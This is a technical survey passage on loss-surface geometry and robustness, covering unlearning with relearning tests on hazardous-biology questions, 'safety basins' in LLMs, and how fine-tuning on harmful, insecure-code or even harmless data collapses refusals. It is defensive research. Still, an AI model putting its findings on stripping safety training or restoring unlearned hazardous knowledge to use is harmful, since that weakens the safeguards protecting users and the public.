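### A case where both kinds of robustness improved

Glowacki (2026), in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, gives a particle physics example in which a network with a flatter loss surface was also more robust to altered inputs. Glowacki trained transformers with about 1.26 million weights to classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, by whether they come from a gluon or a W boson. Some were trained with an ordinary classification loss. Others had an added penalty for giving different outputs for a jet and for the same jet seen from a moving frame of reference.

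Accuracy was nearly the same, at 94.2% without the penalty and 94.0% with it, but with the penalty the largest Hessian eigenvalue was 7.9% as large and the trace 11.9% as large. When Glowacki then added random errors to the particles' momenta, the flatter network's performance fell less across the whole range of errors.

The errors were random, so the experiment does not test attacks. For the curvature and noise measurements, Glowacki used only one network of each kind, the best of three on validation data. The penalty directly trains the network to ignore certain changes in its input, so it could have both made the network less sensitive to noise and flattened the loss surface, without the flatness contributing to the robustness. Comparing networks with the same penalty but different curvature would help separate the two effects.

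## Robustness to further training

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, usually on fewer examples and for a new purpose. It changes the weights from w to w + δ, as rounding or a memory fault does, but here δ is the sum of many gradient steps, each in the direction that lowers the new loss fastest.

During further training, the loss on the new examples determines how the weights change. The damage appears in a second loss, which measures behavior the model should keep, such as refusing dangerous requests. A loss surface over random directions plots the second loss, but the directions are chosen without using the first.

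Random directions are nearly perpendicular to the path that fine-tuning takes, so a loss surface can be flat over a wide range without showing how the loss changes along that path.

### Unlearning and relearning

Unlearning is training that makes a model lose specified knowledge while keeping the rest. The developer collects a forget set, which contains the material to remove, and a retain set of other material, and then minimises

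forget loss + λ · retain loss

The forget loss is low when the model no longer reproduces the forget set. The retain loss is the ordinary loss on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. Relearning is fine-tuning that restores the forgotten knowledge.

To resist relearning, Fan and colleagues apply SAM to the forget loss alone:

min over w of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of forget loss(w + δ) + λ · retain loss(w) ]

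They started from negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that treats the forget set purely as examples of what not to write. They then combined it with SAM and with four other ways of smoothing the loss:

- Randomised smoothing averages the forget loss over random shifts of the weights.
- A gradient penalty adds the length of the gradient to the loss.
- Curvature regularisation penalises changes in the gradient over a short uphill step.
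- Weight averaging takes the mean of several versions of the model saved during unlearning.

The surfaces show the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set over two random Gaussian directions. The loss at the centre should be high, because the model should predict this material badly. After plain NPO, the centre was high but the surface around it was sharp. The surface looked much smoother with any of the five smoothing methods. On the retain set, the surfaces of all these models looked similar, so plotting the loss on general text would not have shown the difference.

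The relearning test measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and lower accuracy means better unlearning.

| Unlearning method | Before relearning | After one pass over 20 examples | After one pass over 60 examples | After three passes over 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
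| NPO with randomised smoothing | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% |
| NPO with curvature regularisation | 25% | 38% | 57% | 48% |
| NPO with gradient penalty | 27% | 39% | 57% | 57% |
| NPO with weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% |

SAM gave the most resistance to relearning in every column, but it lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by two percentage points. It slowed relearning but did not prevent it. After one pass over 60 examples, the model had relearned most of what it had lost.

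Results on copyrighted text were similar. On a set of news articles, unlearning reduced a score for word-for-word recall from 58.3 to 0. Relearning raised it to 56.6 after plain NPO and to 51.5 after NPO with SAM.

### What the surfaces add to the relearning test

The surfaces alone would not have shown which method was best. All five kinds of smoothing visibly flattened the surface, but accuracy after relearning, with three passes over 20 examples, ranged from 41% to 58%. Randomised smoothing directly reduces the average damage from random weight shifts, which is what a surface over random directions shows, yet it lowered accuracy after relearning by only five points compared with plain NPO. SAM lowered it by 22 points, probably because its uphill steps follow a gradient, as relearning does.

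RMU, another unlearning method, also gained little resistance to relearning from a smoother loss surface. It changes only layers 5 to 7 of the model's 32. Fan and colleagues added SAM, perturbing first those three layers and then layers 1 to 7, and the surface became smoother each time. But after relearning with three passes over 20 examples, accuracy was still 59% with SAM, compared with 64% without it. They suggest that RMU resists poorly because relearning can change every layer, while the defence covers only a few.

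The conclusion that smoothing helps therefore rests on the relearning tests. The surfaces suggest why it might help, but they do not show how much resistance a given amount of smoothing provides.

Resistance to relearning also depends on the radius ρ. For a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books, word-for-word recall after relearning was 67.5 with plain NPO, 70.9 with a radius of 0.001, 58.4 with 0.01 and 53.0 with 0.1. The largest radius gave the most resistance by this measure, but it also lowered the model's score on the knowledge it was meant to retain, from 34.7 to 23.9.

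Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, qualify the idea that flatter minima are better. They study image networks that learn the retain set by gradient descent and unlearn the forget set by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on it. In ordinary training, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which seeks flat minima, makes a network less likely to memorise noise than stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does. They prove that in a simple two-layer network, SAM keeps this advantage on the retain set but loses it on the forget set, where it overfits about as much as SGD.

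SAM still helped overall, because it needed less weight on the retain set to preserve the network's performance. But the best results came from Sharp MinMax, a method that splits the network into two parts. One part learns the retain set with SAM, and the other maximises sharpness on the forget set.

Tang and Khanna treat the forget set in the opposite way to Fan and colleagues, but the two results do not contradict each other. Tang and Khanna assess how completely a network forgets, for instance by testing whether an attacker can tell that it was trained on a particular image, while Fan and colleagues test whether the forgetting survives more training. A sharp loss on the forget set could help remove knowledge completely and still make that knowledge easy to restore.

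### Basins in large language models

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, plot task performance instead of loss. They add random noise to every weight and record how often the model still answers correctly or refuses a harmful request. For Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score did not change until the noise exceeded 0.001 per weight. The coding score fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at a noise level of 0.003 and to zero at 0.006.

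The surface therefore looks like a basin with a flat floor and steep walls. Larger models had wider basins. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion weights, had no clear basin, and the 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's. Chen and colleagues did not scale the noise to the magnitude of the weights, so differences in weight scale could account for part of this trend.

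The flat floor also depends on what the vertical axis measures. When Chen and colleagues plotted a score based on the probabilities the model gives to answers, the surface was smooth and had no flat floor. A right-or-wrong score stays constant until those probabilities change enough to alter the answer. They argue that this is only part of the explanation, because inside the basin the model often phrased its answer differently but still got it right.

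Using repeated random draws, they conclude with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave the safety score unchanged at the noise level they tested. A few directions can still be very steep, and they found some by searching for the most damaging shift of the same length as the noise. In all the models they tested, every ability collapsed along these directions at the smallest step they plotted.

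#### Where fine-tuning goes

Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Chen and colleagues took the weight shifts produced by three kinds of fine-tuning, scaled them up to the length of the random noise, and plotted performance along each.

| Fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B | Performance along its direction |
|---|---|
| The developer's own later version, trained on similar data | Much like a random direction |
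| General instructions, unlike the original training data | A narrower and sharper basin |
| Harmful examples | Safety collapses quickly, while other abilities remain intact |

They describe the direction of harmful fine-tuning as nearly the worst case. This fits the plot for safety, but the true worst-case direction destroys every ability, while the harmful direction left mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact. The harmful direction is therefore better described as steep for safety in particular.

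The pattern was similar for a dataset of computer code with hidden security flaws. Earlier work had shown that training on such code can make a model give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. The safety basin was much narrower along the direction of this dataset's gradient than along the direction for secure code, but the basins for general knowledge were about equally wide.

Chen and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moves the weights. Noise of 0.003 per weight has a total length of about 251 in this model. Training on general instructions moved the weights by 0.25 or 3.14, depending on the step size, and training on harmful examples moved them by only 0.071. They conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, although the weights of a distilled DeepSeek model in the same comparison had moved by 359.

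The larger problem is that 251 is the basin's size along random directions. A fine-tuning shift of 0.071 is far shorter, but it could still leave the basin if it points in a direction where safety collapses almost immediately, so its length alone is not enough to tell whether the model is still safe.

### What the basin-size theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues also give a guarantee that holds for every direction, including the worst one. It adapts randomised smoothing, a technique for certifying robustness to altered inputs, to changes in the weights. Let p be a model's average score, between 0 and 1, when random noise of standard deviation σ is added to each weight. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance D, the average score under the same noise is at least

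Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The bound works because noise blurs the landscape. A small shift of the weights barely changes the range of noisy models that the average covers, so the average cannot drop suddenly, however steep the original landscape is.

With their example values of p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the formula gives:

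| Distance moved, D | Guaranteed average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.071 | Almost 0 |

The theorem is correct but guarantees almost nothing for these models, because none of the fine-tuned models measured was within the guaranteed region, which is estimated to extend about 0.01. Even the short fine-tuning run on harmful examples went about seven times that far.

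The guaranteed distance is far shorter than 251 because it must hold even in the most damaging direction, so it depends on σ and not on the number of weights. Doubling σ doubles the guaranteed distance if the model still scores as well under the noise. The paper gives σ as 0.003 in the main text and 0.03 in the appendix. The smaller value fits the measured basins, since coding had already failed completely at 0.006.

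Another limit of the guarantee is that it applies only to the average performance of noisy copies of the model, so the developer would have to add fresh noise to the weights before using them. The guarantee does not limit how badly the fine-tuned model performs without noise, and anyone who has the weights can leave the noise out.

Chen and colleagues also make a more practical conjecture that fine-tuning on data similar to the original training data should do no more damage than random noise. If so, training a model to tolerate noise should reduce forgetting. They tested this by adding noise during the initial training of a small GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. Later fine-tuning on general instructions raised the model's loss on the kind of text it was first trained on from 2.97 to 3.37, compared with a rise from 2.94 to 3.49 for a model trained without noise.

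This supports training for wide basins as a way to limit ordinary forgetting. It does not test protection against harmful fine-tuning, whose direction is much steeper.

### Along and across the alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, use directions with a known meaning instead of random ones. One is the alignment direction, which they compute by subtracting the weights of a base model from those of its aligned (safety-trained) version. The other is a harmful direction, which they obtain by fine-tuning on harmful data. The surface's height is the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

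Safety survived much larger shifts along the alignment direction:

| Model | Tolerated shift, alignment direction | Tolerated shift, harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call this shape a narrow safety basin. Safety must eventually fall along the alignment direction too, because moving all the way back along it leads to the base model, which lacks the safeguards.

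They also argue that shifts perpendicular to the alignment direction are dangerous in general, but their measurements support only the weaker claim that one such direction is dangerous. The harmful direction was at about 89.96 degrees to the alignment direction and random directions were at about 89.5 degrees, so both were almost perpendicular to it. Random shifts nevertheless preserved safety over a wide range, so most of the vast number of perpendicular directions do little damage.

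AsFT, the training method the paper is named after, penalizes the part of each weight change perpendicular to the alignment direction. In one test, Llama-2-7B learned to classify news articles from 1,000 examples, a tenth of which were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, it gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of harmful requests. With the penalty, it did so for 4.0%, and accuracy on the news task was 84.3% in both cases.

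As a control, Yang and colleagues penalised movement along the alignment direction instead of perpendicular to it, and this did not reduce unsafe answers. But almost any weight change is nearly perpendicular to a single fixed direction, so the penalty in AsFT may work largely by limiting how far the weights move overall. Comparing it with a penalty on total distance moved would show how much the choice of direction contributes.

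### How curvature can steer harmless training

Fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the examples are harmless and the first steps avoid the sensitive directions. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose that this happens because fine-tuning updates are not random and their direction changes during training. They accept that a random update would usually do little damage.

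A model with two weights, u and v, shows the mechanism. Suppose safety depends only on v, and moving v away from zero adds 50v² to the safety loss. The new task's loss is −u − uv, and training starts at u = v = 0.

At the start, the new loss has a slope of −1 along u and 0 along v, so the first step changes only u and does not affect safety. But the slope along v is −u, so once u has grown, training also increases v. After training for time t, u is about t and v is about t²/2, which makes the safety loss about 12.5t⁴.

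| Training time t | Shift in v | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Each doubling of the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16, so the damage is almost invisible at first and then grows quickly. A surface of the safety loss could show how steep the v direction is, but not that training will turn towards it, because the turn comes from the term −uv in the new task's loss.

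Springer and colleagues prove a general version under three conditions. The first is that safety depends mainly on a few directions with high curvature. The second is that the initial gradient of the new task is nearly perpendicular to those directions. The third is that the curvature of the new loss bends the path towards them, with a strength they call γ. They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to changes in its weights. This matrix equals the Hessian of the safety loss if the aligned model is already optimal for safety, as they assume.

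Under these conditions, the shift in the sensitive directions, weighted by their curvature, is at least

(γ/2)t² − εt − O(t³)

where ε limits how much the initial gradient overlaps with those directions, and O(t³) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as t³ when t is small. If ε is negligible, the safety loss grows at least as fast as about γ²t⁴/8, which in the two-weight example is 12.5t⁴.

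The loss of safety is inevitable, as the paper claims, only if the bending term γ is large enough. If γ is zero, the bound does not guarantee any loss of safety. The proof also covers only a short period early in training.

#### What the experiments support

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on seven datasets. Another model then rated their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). The table shows some of the results from runs in which fine-tuning could change all the weights.

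| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

For each fine-tuned model they also computed an overlap score, which measures how far the weight change extends along the sensitive directions. The score was generally higher for the more harmful datasets. One exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions selected by their gradients, which raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models without a clearly higher overlap score. Another was the mathematics problems, which were in the low-overlap group but made Qwen almost as harmful as the bad medical advice did.

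The score did not track harm as clearly when they used LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. LLaMA's harmfulness was 1.10 after LoRA training on either the summaries or the mathematics problems, slightly below its original 1.11, which contradicts their statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

These experiments support the claim that the direction of a weight change matters for safety. They are weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the overlap score measures where the weights ended up, not what made their path curve. Springer and colleagues did not compute γ, which they say would take too much computation. Each model also has only one harmfulness rating, so the results cannot show whether damage grows with the fourth power of time.

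*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also looks at curvature during harmless fine-tuning. It finds that safety can collapse even without examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Such examples can also break safety, but the paper disputes the common explanation that a small number of them cause the collapse.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, safety training left the model flatter than the baseline, as measured by the Fisher information matrix, though the model could still have a few sharp directions. Harmless fine-tuning then concentrated sharpness in the late feedforward layers, where, according to the paper, it disrupted the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. A loss surface drawn before fine-tuning would not have shown this change, so checking for it requires measuring curvature and refusals again as training proceeds.
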